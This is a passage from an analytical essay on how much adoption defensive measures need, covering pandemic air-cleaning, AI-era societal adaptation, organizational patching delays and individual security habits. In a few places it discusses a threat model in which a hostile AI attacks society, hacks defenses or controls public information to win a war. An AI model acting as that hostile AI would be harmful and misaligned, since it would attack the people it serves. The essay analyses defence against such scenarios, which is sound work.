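Buterin may instead have meant his factors as averages over a whole society, with incomplete adoption already included. They would then imply a minimum level of coverage. Even with perfect equipment, cleaner air can cut a society's transmission fourfold only if at least 75% of it would otherwise have happened where the air is now treated. Testing can cut transmission threefold only if at least two thirds of it would otherwise have come from people who now test themselves and quarantine. On either reading,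 an 18-fold cut needs most of society to take part.

Buterin expects readers to find some of the countermeasures feasible but "unrealistic to deploy into the real world on a short timeline", and in many cases he agrees. He replies that the scenario he is answering is not set in today's world, and that if an AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, its rivals could install lamps and filters. A later section examines this claim. He also names three preconditions for protecting more than "a small community of hobbyists". Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's defenses by hacking, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defense. The third condition concerns adoption, because an attacker who can persuade people not to protect themselves doesn't need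 to defeat the protection.

How much coverage is enough also depends on what counts as success. Buterin aims for deterrence, which is a lower standard than stopping every infection. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. In comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo accepted that such measures could keep the AI from winning with a single strike, but he doubted that they would stop it from winning the war. He wrote that France could make its power grid and networks immune to hacking and still have to beat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. If he is right, the plan fails against that enemy at any level of adoption. Deterrence may require less coverage than the table shows, but nobody has worked out how much less.

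### Clean air in actual buildings

Cleaner air contributes the largest of Buterin's three factors, and researchers have studied its coverage more closely than that of the other two. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, a 2023 report that its authors have since replaced with a newer version, contains a short estimate of what treating the air in public buildings could achieve. It assumes that 95% of transmission happens indoors, that 80% happens in public spaces such as offices, schools and restaurants, and that ideal adoption of ventilation, filters and germicidal light cuts transmission there by 90%. The product is

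0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 68%

By this estimate, ideal adoption would stop a disease with an R0 of up to about 3.2. Half that adoption would cut transmission by 34%, enough to stop only diseases with an R0 below about 1.5. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities call the estimate extremely rough and say nobody can expect ideal adoption. They estimate that upgrading all commercial buildings in the United States would cost about $214 billion, or $21 billion a year for a decade. Even then, they count the program as only about 29% of the effort needed against a pathogen as contagious as measles. Their goal is a 98% cut in transmission, and they measure progress on a logarithmic scale, so reaching it would take between three and four programs of this strength, each reducing the transmission that remains after the others.

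By their figures, the 18-fold estimate also has a gap. If 95% of transmission is indoors and 80% of that is in public spaces, treating every public building reaches only 76% of transmission. Buterin's fourfold factor then falls to 2.3, and the total cut falls to about 10.5-fold even if everyone adopts the other two measures, which is too little to stop measles from spreading. To get a fourfold cut from public buildings alone, the equipment would have to stop nearly 99% of the transmission inside them. The plan therefore needs either near-perfect equipment or clean air in private homes, where building inspectors rarely go and each household decides for itself.

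Ventilation alone probably can't achieve a fourfold cut everywhere. *Healthy indoor air is our fundamental need* reports calculations for a classroom and a barracks in which nobody had immunity. Even at a high ventilation rate of 14 liters per second per person, one person infected with a pathogen such as adenovirus or the Covid virus could still infect more than one other at a single event. The article recommends adding germicidal ultraviolet light.

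Much recent interest is in far-UVC, ultraviolet light at roughly 200 to 230 nanometers. It inactivates microbes but does not get through the outer layers of the skin or eye, so lamps could run in occupied rooms. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, by a staff member of the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, describes a test in which the lamps had the same effect as replacing all the air in a room 184 times an hour; the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends at least five for workplaces. *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* expresses equal confidence in the light's effect on microbes in a room, but says that nobody knows how much this reduces infections overall, and that very few people have thought about how to drive adoption.

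MRC-IDE's *Blueprint final report* addresses coverage most directly, by simulating individual people moving among homes, schools, workplaces and leisure venues. The modelers placed far-UVC lamps only outside homes, either at random or in the riskiest locations first. They varied coverage from zero to 80% of the floor area and efficacy from 40% to 80%, and ran each combination 25 times. One virus resembled seasonal influenza, with an R0 of about 1.35 to 1.5, and the other resembled the Covid virus, with an R0 of 2.5.

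The Covid-like virus caused an epidemic in every run, even with 80% coverage, 80% efficacy and the lamps in the riskiest places, although the best deployments cut the peak by about 60%. Stopping a virus with an R0 of 2.5 requires preventing 60% of all transmission. Lamps placed at random with 80% coverage and 80% efficacy prevent 64% of the transmission outside homes and none inside them, so they can reach 60% overall only if no more than about 6% of transmission happens at home. Putting the lamps in the riskiest places raises the 64% somewhat, but not enough to prevent an epidemic in the simulations.

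The influenza-like virus was easier to stop. Targeted lamps with 80% efficacy prevented its epidemic entirely at high coverage. MRC-IDE gives that coverage as 60% or more in one passage and 80% or more in another. The effects were small at the low coverage typical of a new technology. With lamps of 60% efficacy in a random 10% of the space, the share of people who caught the influenza-like virus fell from 61.2% to 57.9%, and the epidemic peaked six days later. For the Covid-like virus, the share fell from 89.6% to 88.5%, and the peak came two days later. Putting the same number of lamps in the riskiest places increased the delay to 16 days for the influenza-like virus and six days for the Covid-like virus. Buterin's sketch has vaccine instructions arriving within weeks, so a 16-day delay might matter there, but a two-day delay would not.

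Low coverage is more worthwhile against diseases that are always present. At 80% efficacy, lamps in a random 10% of the space reduced annual infections by 8.8% for the influenza-like virus and 3.7% for the Covid-like one. At 30% coverage, the reductions were 26.3% and 9.8%. Early buyers therefore benefit every winter, long before coverage is high enough to stop a pandemic, so clean air is more likely to be widely adopted than a device that is useful only in an emergency.

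These results come from one model, and the evidence is still limited. *Modelling the public-health impact of indoor air quality interventions*, a preprint from June 2026, describes the effect of better indoor air on whole populations as "poorly quantified".

Advocates of far-UVC discuss what holds adoption back. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025), a commentary on Blueprint Biosecurity's plan for the technology, lists regulatory uncertainty, missing standards for safety and performance, and inconsistent implementation in hospitals. *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?* points to an externality. A restaurant owner pays for the lamps, but much of the benefit goes to people the diners would otherwise have infected elsewhere. The essay's proposals include equipping many public buildings in one area, for example every non-residential building in a college town. That is a definite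 adoption target, though for a single town. Residents would meet one another mostly in treated air, so more of the benefit would stay in the town that paid for it, and researchers could measure the effect on infections.

### Adaptation against a deadline

Some plans cover much more than infectious disease. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the falling cost of building a model with a given ability. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups can build capable systems, controlling all of them becomes impractical, so society also has to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

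The paper sorts possible measures by when they interrupt the harm. Its running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend against the rest by training staff, flagging suspicious messages and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy by storing false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't tell which to trust.

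Bernardi and colleagues give no adoption figures, and their examples would need very different amounts of it. Suppose a company trains its 1,000 employees to spot scams, and the training sticks with 95% of them. A criminal can still target the other 50. If the company lets only ten people open the sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval, the habits of the other 990 matter much less. Both measures count as defense in the framework, but the first depends on nearly everyone and the second on one decision by management. Backup power for hospitals, another of their examples, protects each hospital that buys it regardless of what the others do. The framework as a whole therefore doesn't depend on mass adoption, though some of its defenses do.

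They do discuss why a known remedy might go unused. Government, companies and the public may not share an understanding of the danger, institutions may lack the money or skill to act, and countries may fail to coordinate. As a precedent, they cite smoking, which societies took decades to act against after its harms were widely understood. They add that AI may create new problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

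In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that society has limited time to adapt to new AI capabilities before they spread. The most advanced models are expensive at first, but the cost of matching them falls quickly. A capability that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her suggestions include educating the operators of critical infrastructure, building new security tools into "broadly deployed defensive software", stockpiling protective equipment, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

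"Broadly deployed" is as close as Toner comes to an adoption figure, and she describes her list as a sketch by a non-expert. The coverage that counts in her plan is the coverage on the day the buffer ends. If the buffer lasts B months, the defense takes d months to build and test, and a further share a of users adopts it each month after that, coverage at the deadline is

a × (B − d)

up to a maximum of 100%. With invented figures of 18 months for the buffer, 12 months for development and 5% of users a month, coverage is 30%. Six more months would double it to 60%, because all the extra time goes to adoption. This is a strong argument for the two ways Toner proposes to lengthen the buffer, which are short delays before dangerous capabilities become widely available and better forecasts of which ones are coming. Buterin's January essay has a related idea for an emergency. He would support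 the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking, or overhauling the security of infrastructure operators could prove extremely difficult. In those cases, she thinks society may not avoid catastrophic attacks. She claims only that using the buffer well is a better bet than trying to restrict access forever.

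### Software that ships without flaws

Defense plans for software are the most likely to reduce what users have to do. If capable AI tools for finding bugs or proving code correct are openly available, Buterin expects developers to run them on every new version and remove the flaws before release. Users would then not need to install patches for those flaws. He therefore rejects the common view that the most anyone can do is patch flaws quickly as they turn up. He expects bugs to persist where programmers have trouble specifying what they want and in components where security matters little, but not in code that people's lives depend on.

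This plan shifts most of the work from millions of owners to far fewer developers, but it doesn't fix the software people already run. If every product released from today were flawless and owners replaced a fifth of their remaining old systems each year, only 49% of systems would be safe after three years. A hospital scanner that stays in service for 15 years would be among the last to be replaced. Until they are replaced, old systems still depend on patches. Bernardi and colleagues hope that the most advanced models will find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them, but owners would still have to install the fixes.

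Buterin proposes making the owner or operator of any equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A company that neglected its servers would then risk paying for damage to others, which would encourage adoption without requiring anyone to buy a particular defense. He does not estimate how many owners would respond. The incentive would be weak for a firm that expects to go bankrupt after any large claim.

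Buterin considers universal adoption only in his plan for public debate, and he gives up on it there. He wants people to have AI assistants on their own devices that are loyal to them and warn them of scams and manipulation. He calls universal adoption "a very difficult goal", especially on a short schedule, and suggests that protecting the people who make the key decisions may be enough, an approach that needs few adopters.

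### Stated and implied coverage

The objection's first premise is that defensive strategies need high coverage. This holds most clearly for plans to stop a very contagious disease with air treatment, testing and immune boosts. It is much less clear for the adaptation plans, which mix measures that nearly everyone must adopt with measures that need a single decision. Figures in the table that do not appear in the published plans come from the calculations above.

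| Plan | Type of defense | Coverage required | Do the authors state it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic sketch for 2042 (Buterin) | Total-effort | 60% of people following the protocol, plus an unknown amount of filtered air | Only the 60% |
| 18-fold cut in transmission (Buterin) | Total-effort | About 52% of transmission for each measure at an R0 of 3, 97% at an R0 of 15 | No |
| Air treatment in public buildings (1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities) | Total-effort, built-in | All indoor public spaces for a 68% cut | Yes, as an ideal they do not expect |
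| Far-UVC outside homes (MRC-IDE) | Total-effort, built-in | At least 60% or 80% of floor area for an influenza-like virus; 80% is too little at an R0 of 2.5 | Yes |
| Societal adaptation (Bernardi and colleagues) | Mixed | From one manager's decision to nearly all staff | No |
| Adaptation buffers (Toner) | Mixed | "Broadly deployed" software before the buffer ends | In words only |
| Removing flaws before release (Buterin) | Best-shot for finding flaws; depends on the attack for running the repaired code | Developers of critical software, then the owners of old systems | No |
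| Personal AI assistants against manipulation (Buterin) | Private for each user; total-effort for collective decisions | Everyone, or only key decision-makers | In words only |

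## Why organizations leave known flaws unpatched

Plans for safer software mostly rely on whoever runs the software to install fixes. A vendor can publish a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but many organizations that need it take months to install it, and some never do. Several companies have measured this delay across thousands of organizations.

### How long flaws stay open

The most recent figures come from Moody's, a credit rating agency that counts weak security among the risks of lending to a company. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers already exploit and 107 days to patch others. Moody's published these medians in October 2026, but the data are from February and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, and the agency warned that patching times might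 have changed since. Moody's had reported the same medians in March in *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026), along with a median of 59 days for flaws that criminals use in ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays.

The flaws that attackers already exploit come from a catalog that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, started in 2021 to help defenders decide what to fix first. The catalog seems to help, since median fix times are shortest for the most dangerous flaws, but half of the ransomware flaws are still open after two months. Bitsight, a security ratings company in which Moody's has invested, collected the data by examining the Internet-facing systems of more than 9,000 organizations that Moody's rates. This method doesn't depend on what companies admit, but it misses flaws that aren't visible from outside.

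Verizon's annual study of data breaches also found slow patching. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the more than 13,000 organizations in the 2026 edition fully fixed only 26% of the catalog's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Exploiting a flaw became the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches, up from 20%.

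Data of this kind includes few small firms, but the UK government surveys them every year. In its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 34% of businesses and 20% of charities had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days. The figure for businesses was only slightly higher than the 32% in the previous survey.

The medians of 87 and 43 days differ partly because they measure different things. Qualys, which sells tools for managing software flaws and gave Verizon more than a billion repair records, reports an even lower median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). If a company has ten servers with the same flaw and repairs nine in the first week and the last in the eighth, the typical server waits no more than a week, but the company takes eight weeks to get rid of the flaw. A median that covers only completed repairs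 also leaves out the machines that nobody ever fixes.

Organizations may be falling behind on patching without working any less. Abbasi reports that in 2025 they closed more of the flaws listed by CISA than in any earlier year, but 35% of the flaws on individual machines were still open 28 days after listing, up from 27% in 2024. The number of flaws to close had grown by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. Some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, since the median number of listed flaws per organization in Verizon's study rose less, from 11 to 16. Abbasi concludes that adding staff or tools cannot close the gap and that companies need automated repair, which is close to what Qualys sells. In his data, a minority of organizations consistently do better by patching likely targets before CISA lists them.

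### Why the last repairs take longest

A median says little about the slowest systems. Suppose that owners patch at a steady rate, so that the same fraction of the remaining systems gets its patch each day, and that the median is 87 days. The share of systems still exposed after t days is then

2^(−t/87)

This is 96% after 5 days, 79% after 30 and 24% after 180.

In practice, the tail of unpatched systems is longer because some owners patch much more slowly than others. Suppose half of all systems belong to teams with a median patch time of 30 days and the other half to teams with a median of 419 days. The overall median is still 87 days, but many more systems remain unpatched at later dates.

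| Days after the patch | Exposed, all owners equally fast | Exposed, half fast and half slow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 94% |
| 30 | 79% | 73% |
| 180 | 24% | 38% |
| 365 | 5% | 27% |

After a year, nearly all the systems still exposed are ones that are slow to be patched. A flaw that has been open for months is therefore less likely to be patched in the next month than a new one.

The Qualys data show a long tail of unrepaired flaws. If 35% of flaws are open after 28 days and the rate of repair stayed constant, 9% would be open after about 64 days and only 0.1% after 180. Abbasi instead describes a share that has stopped falling at 9%, or about 47 million flaws on individual machines with no near-term prospect of repair. When a defense is only as strong as its weakest link, these remaining flaws matter more than the median repair time.

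### WannaCry in the English health service

On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry spread between computers through a flaw in Windows, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Fifty-nine days earlier, on March 14, Microsoft had published a patch for the versions of Windows it still supported. In *Investigation* (2017), the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, traced what happened in the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

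In 2014, well before the patch, the government told hospital trusts, which run NHS hospitals, to have plans to move off old software such as Windows XP by April 2015. Two official reviews warned in July 2016 that cyberattacks could cut off access to patient records, but the Department of Health did not publish its formal response until a year later, after WannaCry. In March and April 2017, NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, sent critical alerts telling organizations to install the Windows patch.

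After the alerts went out, the department had no formal way of checking whether anyone had followed them. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make a trust fix anything. National bodies knew about the danger and had good reason to think that trusts were badly prepared, but each trust decided for itself whether to patch.

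WannaCry locked 34 trusts out of their devices. Another 46 reported disruption, in many cases because they had switched off their own systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 general practices. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 canceled appointments, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not activated its kill switch that evening.

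Old software was a smaller part of the problem than one might expect from the warnings about Windows XP. NHS Digital told the National Audit Office that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and for which a patch existed. Most of the failure was therefore in uptake, the third of the five steps in getting a defense in place. A second line of defense also failed, since trusts could have kept WannaCry out even without the patch by managing their Internet-facing firewalls properly.

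### Equifax

Equifax, a credit reporting company, had more authority over its own computers than NHS Digital had over hospitals, and it still left a critical flaw open. In 2017, attackers stole data on 148 million people, more than half of American adults. After a 14-month investigation, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee called the breach entirely preventable (*Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, 2018).

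According to the full report, the makers of Apache Struts, free software for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw and published a fix on March 7, 2017. Two days later, Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 employees, telling them to patch within 48 hours. Nobody patched the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. That website ran on a system dating from the 1970s. The team scanned for the flaw on March 15 and found nothing, because the scan did not search the folder where Struts was installed.

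Attackers broke into Equifax through its website on May 13 and stayed for 76 days. They found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which gave them access to 48 databases unrelated to the website. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but the digital certificate it needed had expired 19 months earlier. When staff renewed the certificate on July 29, they noticed the suspicious traffic almost immediately. The House Oversight Committee counted more than 300 expired certificates at Equifax, 79 of them for monitoring domains critical to the business.

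Equifax left a known flaw unpatched by mistake, rather than by deciding to take the risk. Its security team learned of the flaw within a day, and its policy required a repair within two. The repair was missed because nobody confirmed that the person responsible for the website had received the instruction, and the scan that should have caught the mistake wrongly showed no problem. The committee staff described "an execution gap between IT policy development and operation".

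### Fear of breaking what works

Organizations sometimes delay patches deliberately, often because a patch can break things. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Steve Beattie and colleagues (2002) modeled the best time to install a patch. The risk from a faulty patch falls over time as other users find the faults and the vendor corrects them, while the risk of a break-in grows as attackers learn to use the unpatched flaw. Using data on past patches, Beattie and colleagues estimated that 10 and 30 days after release were good times to install.

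A simple version of the calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a patch has a 5% chance of a fault that would cost the firm $200,000, so installing it on the day of release carries an expected loss of $10,000. Suppose this loss shrinks as others find the faults, which takes ten days on average. Waiting one more day at time t then saves about

$1,000 × e^(−t/10)

If the firm also has a 0.01% chance each day of a break-in costing $2 million, waiting costs an average of $200 a day. The best time to install is after about 16 days, when the daily saving from waiting has fallen to $200. If attackers are already using the flaw and the daily chance is five times as high, waiting costs an average of $1,000 a day and the firm should patch at once.

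These numbers are invented, but they suggest that fear of faulty patches can justify a delay of weeks more easily than one of months. With the same assumptions about the patch, an 87-day wait would be optimal only if a day of exposure cost the firm 17 cents. The 2002 estimates are also probably too long for today, because attackers have become faster. According to the security company Flashpoint, cited by Moody's, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025.

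Waiting briefly before installing an update can protect an organization from a faulty one. In the largest recent example, on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The update contained data for recognizing attacks and did not patch a flaw, but it showed how much damage a trusted supplier can do. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, so a one-day delay would have prevented the crash. Customers could not delay it, however, because it went even to those who had asked to stay a version behind on the main program.

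Administrators' incentives may further delay patching. If a patch takes down a hospital's booking system, everyone knows who installed it. If the administrator postpones the patch, there will probably be no break-in that month, and if there is one, the attackers will get most of the blame.

Security leaders cite disruption as a reason for leaving known flaws unpatched. The best recent figures come from a survey of 1,300 security leaders that Chainguard published in October 2026. Chainguard has a commercial interest in the results because it sells software components with known flaws already removed. According to *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026), larger companies blamed operational disruption (48%) and competing revenue priorities (46%), while smaller ones cited the difficulty of testing patches (59%).

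In the survey, 66% of leaders at companies with over $1 billion in revenue admit to knowingly leaving serious flaws unpatched "at least sometimes", compared with 27% at companies with under $250 million. Large companies could be more likely to leave a flaw open because they have more flaws to patch, even if they are no more careless. If every company had a 1% chance of leaving each serious flaw open, a company with 31 such flaws would have a 27% chance of leaving at least one open, and a company with 108 would have a 66% chance. Moody's likewise attributes the larger number of unpatched flaws at companies with over 10,000 employees to the size of their networks, according to SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity*.

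Security leaders also suggest they can patch faster than scanners find companies doing. In the Chainguard survey, 19% said they could patch a newly discovered flaw within a day and another 51% within three days. These may be honest estimates of what a company could do in an emergency, but as a guide to ordinary practice they are hard to reconcile with the medians from Bitsight and Verizon. Leaving a flaw open is not always negligent. A security specialist quoted by The IT Nerd points out that a serious flaw may give an attacker no usable path into the company, and that owners can isolate a system they cannot fix quickly.

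### Forgotten systems and old ones

An organization cannot patch a program it does not know it has. Equifax had this problem before the breach. According to a 2019 Senate subcommittee report, the company's own auditors found in 2015 that it lacked a complete inventory of its systems and relied on an "honor system" for patching.

Flaws are harder to patch in components hidden inside other programs. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that records what a program does and was built into thousands of products. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2022), a panel of officials and industry experts, found that many organizations struggled to find where they were using it. One federal department spent 33,000 hours responding. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, even though a fix had been available from the start.

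Old software may have no patch to install, and replacing it can mean replacing the machine it controls or rewriting the programs that depend on it. John Strand, who owns a company that sells security testing, told The IT Nerd that banks and the US Defense Department keep planning to replace old systems and then postponing the work. Sharon Hagi of Finite State, which sells tools for checking the software inside devices, added that fixes for connected equipment spend months in engineering, testing and certification before customers decide whether to accept them, and that some devices cannot receive updates at all.

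### Split responsibility

Even a known, supported system can go unpatched for a long time when several people must first agree to the patch. The most detailed evidence comes from *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Nesara Dissanayake and colleagues, 2022), which analyzed 132 delayed patching tasks from a four-year period at two healthcare organizations and observed meetings of eight teams. Coordination problems were the most prominent cause of delay, and most delays arose during deployment, when someone had to install the patch on working systems.

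The study does not show how common delays are, because it included only delayed tasks. But it suggests why supplying patches faster would help less than it seems to. Suppose a hospital needs a week to learn about a patch, a week to test it and six weeks to agree with the clinical departments on a time to restart their systems. If the first two steps took no time, the total would fall only from eight weeks to six.

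In small firms, patching is often nobody's job. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* interviewed the person most responsible for security at each organization. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, only 3% of these people had a role in IT, and most of the others were owners or managers. About 48% of all businesses used an outside security provider, and the head of one small business said that the provider "has the final say". This can work well, but the owner may assume that the provider handles every patch when the contract covers only some.

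Advice alone has limited effect on such firms. Among businesses that remembered seeing government guidance on security, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing, up from 39% a year earlier.

### Delay that suits the firm and harms others

A careful firm can have a good reason to wait for months if every round of patching means shutting something down. Suppose a shutdown costs K, new flaws appear at a rate of λ per day, and each open flaw costs the firm r per day in expected losses. Patching every T days then costs K/T + λrT/2 per day on average, which is lowest when

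T = √(2K / (λr))

If each shutdown costs $10,000, a new flaw appears every ten days and each open flaw causes an expected loss of $10 per day, the firm should patch every 141 days. The average flaw then stays open for about 71 days. Even without laziness or mistakes, the firm's delay is close to the medians that Moody's reports.

This calculation counts only the firm's own losses. If each open flaw also costs customers and other companies an expected $30 a day, the total is $40 a day and the best interval for everyone is 71 days, so the firm patches half as often as it should. Because the interval depends on the square root of the loss, the firm waits twice as long as it should when outsiders' losses are three times its own, and four times as long when they are fifteen times its own.

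*Network Software Security and User Incentives* (Terrence August and Tunay Tunca, 2006) models how users decide whether to patch. In the model, every user who doesn't patch makes an attack on the other unpatched users more likely. Only users with much to lose patch. As more of them do, the danger to the rest falls, and so does their incentive to patch. Voluntary patching therefore stops short of full coverage even if everyone understands the risk.

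The size of the problem depends on who suffers the damage. In a simplified case, users' possible losses are spread evenly between zero and $1,000, patching costs each user $80, and an unpatched user's chance of infection is half the unpatched share. If each user decides alone, 40% don't patch. Their total cost would be lowest with 33% unpatched, but only about 2% lower, so free riding among users does little harm. If each infection also costs outsiders three times what it costs the owner, the combined cost to users and outsiders is lowest with 16% unpatched. But the users have no new reason to patch, so 40% still don't, and the combined cost is 57% higher than it needs to be.

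People outside a company bear much of the damage when it is breached. Murphy and Stone note that a company is rarely liable for what customers lose when their email addresses or card numbers leak, and that many firms sharply increase security spending only after an attack. Most of the people whose data Equifax lost were not its customers, so they could not have taken their business elsewhere. Equifax settled with US regulators in 2019 for at least $575 million and up to $700 million, or between $4 and $5 per person affected.

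Equifax itself, however, also lost more than $1 billion, including legal and technical costs. Patching within 48 hours would have been far cheaper for both the company and the public, so indifference to other people's losses doesn't explain the failure well. Higher liability or a government deadline gives a firm a reason to shorten a delay it has chosen. These measures help less when managers have already ordered the patch, unless they also lead managers to find out which systems the firm owns and check that the patch was installed.

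## Why individuals skip protective tools

People also neglect protection when no employer or security team is involved, even if it is free and takes a few minutes to set up. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users are right to ignore most security advice because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. Security specialists had long blamed laziness or ignorance.

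### The cost of a minute a day

By Herley's standard, a piece of advice is worth following only if

cost < Δp × H

where Δp is the amount by which it lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. He measures both sides mainly in time.

Herley's clearest example is phishing, in which criminals copy a bank's website to collect passwords. Careful users can spot many of the copies by reading the web address. Herley put the share of users who fell for phishing at 0.37% a year and assumed that each victim lost ten hours dealing with the consequences, which averages out to 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much time as it would save even if it prevented all phishing. Checking would save time overall only if it took less than 0.36 seconds a day.

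The gap is just as large in money. Herley valued the time of the roughly 180 million US adults online at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. At that rate, a minute a day from each of them was worth $15.9 billion a year, while direct losses from phishing were about $60 million, or 33 cents per user. Banks usually refunded those losses.

Other advice did little better. The typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords. Using a different password for every account would have meant remembering almost four times as many, and would not have helped against a program that records keystrokes. Browsers also warned users when they could not verify a site's identity, but Herley knew of no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. He wanted experts to give less advice and direct it at the people most at risk, but he did not tell people to ignore all of it.

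The 0.37% is probably the weakest number in this argument today. In FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), an online survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 17% said they knew that at least one of their accounts had been compromised in the past year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the survey asked about every kind of account theft. The FIDO Alliance is also an industry body that promotes a replacement for passwords. But if 17% is right and each theft still takes up ten hours of the victim's time, perfect protection would save each user an average of 102 minutes a year. A precaution that takes a minute a day would still use more time than it saves, but a ten-minute setup that prevents even a fifth of thefts would save about 20 minutes a year.

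Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested how well people make this calculation. They gave 150 online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told each worker the chance that a hack would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of that risk two-factor login would remove (50% or 90%). Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, in this case a texted code. With the lowest risk and the weakest protection, it was worth 2.5 cents to the worker, about what someone on the site typically earned in 18 seconds. With the highest risk and the strongest protection, it was worth $2.25.

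In the first round, 51% of participants turned on two-factor login. The share who made the choice that paid best was 48% in the first round and 58% in the second. Where the risk was highest and two-factor login was always worth using, 63% made the right choice in the first round and 75% in the second. Where the risk was lowest and it was never worth using, 33% and then 46% made the right choice. People responded to costs and risks, as Herley's theory predicts, but many also adopted protection that wasn't worth their time. Habit mattered more than the stated risk. First-round choices explained about 35% of the variation in second-round choices, while the experimental conditions explained 15% of the variation in the first round. Outside an experiment, nobody tells users their exact risk, so they probably choose less well.

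### When a lapse harms someone else

Despite its title, Herley's paper does not count the harm that one user's carelessness does to other people. By "externalities" he means the indirect costs of crime, including the effort users spend on avoiding it. If X is the average harm to others each time someone becomes a victim, advice is worthwhile for society when

cost < Δp × (H + X)

Spending a minute a day checking addresses to avoid phishing is worthwhile only if X is at least 163 times the victim's own loss, or about $24,000. That is implausible for most personal shopping accounts but quite possible for an employee's password. Suppose that one stolen password in twenty leads to a break-in that costs the employer and its customers $1 million, which makes X $50,000. If checking addresses prevents half of all phishing, it takes $88 worth of each employee's time per year and saves about $93, of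 which 27 cents goes to the employee.

Spam is another example. Criminals often send it through infected home computers whose owners notice little. Herley cites a campaign of 350 million messages that brought in $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each wasted two seconds, recipients lost time worth more than $28,000. The owner of an infected computer bears almost none of that loss, so a rational owner may do nothing about the infection. Herley's argument explains low uptake well, but it does not show that low uptake is harmless.

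### Encrypted email

Some tools are too hard to use even for people who are willing to spend the time. The best-known demonstration is *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999), which tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting email. Whitten and Tygar chose it because its interface was good by the standards of ordinary software.

PGP gives each user two keys. A sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Whitten and Tygar asked twelve experienced email users, none of whom knew how this worked, to act as volunteers in a political campaign. They had 90 minutes to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five team members in a signed and encrypted message.

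"Why Johnny Can't Encrypt" (1999) tested whether twelve people could use PGP 5.0 to send a signed and encrypted email to their teammates within 90 minutes. Four succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it. Seven encrypted the message with their own public keys, so their teammates couldn't read it, and only two of those seven corrected the mistake in time. Another participant generated a key pair for each teammate instead of for himself.

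With so few participants, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. It would probably be lower in ordinary life, where people are trying to send an email and give little or no thought to security. Encrypted email also works only if both the sender and the recipient can use it. If a third of people can use it and people email each other at random, only a ninth of pairs can exchange encrypted messages.

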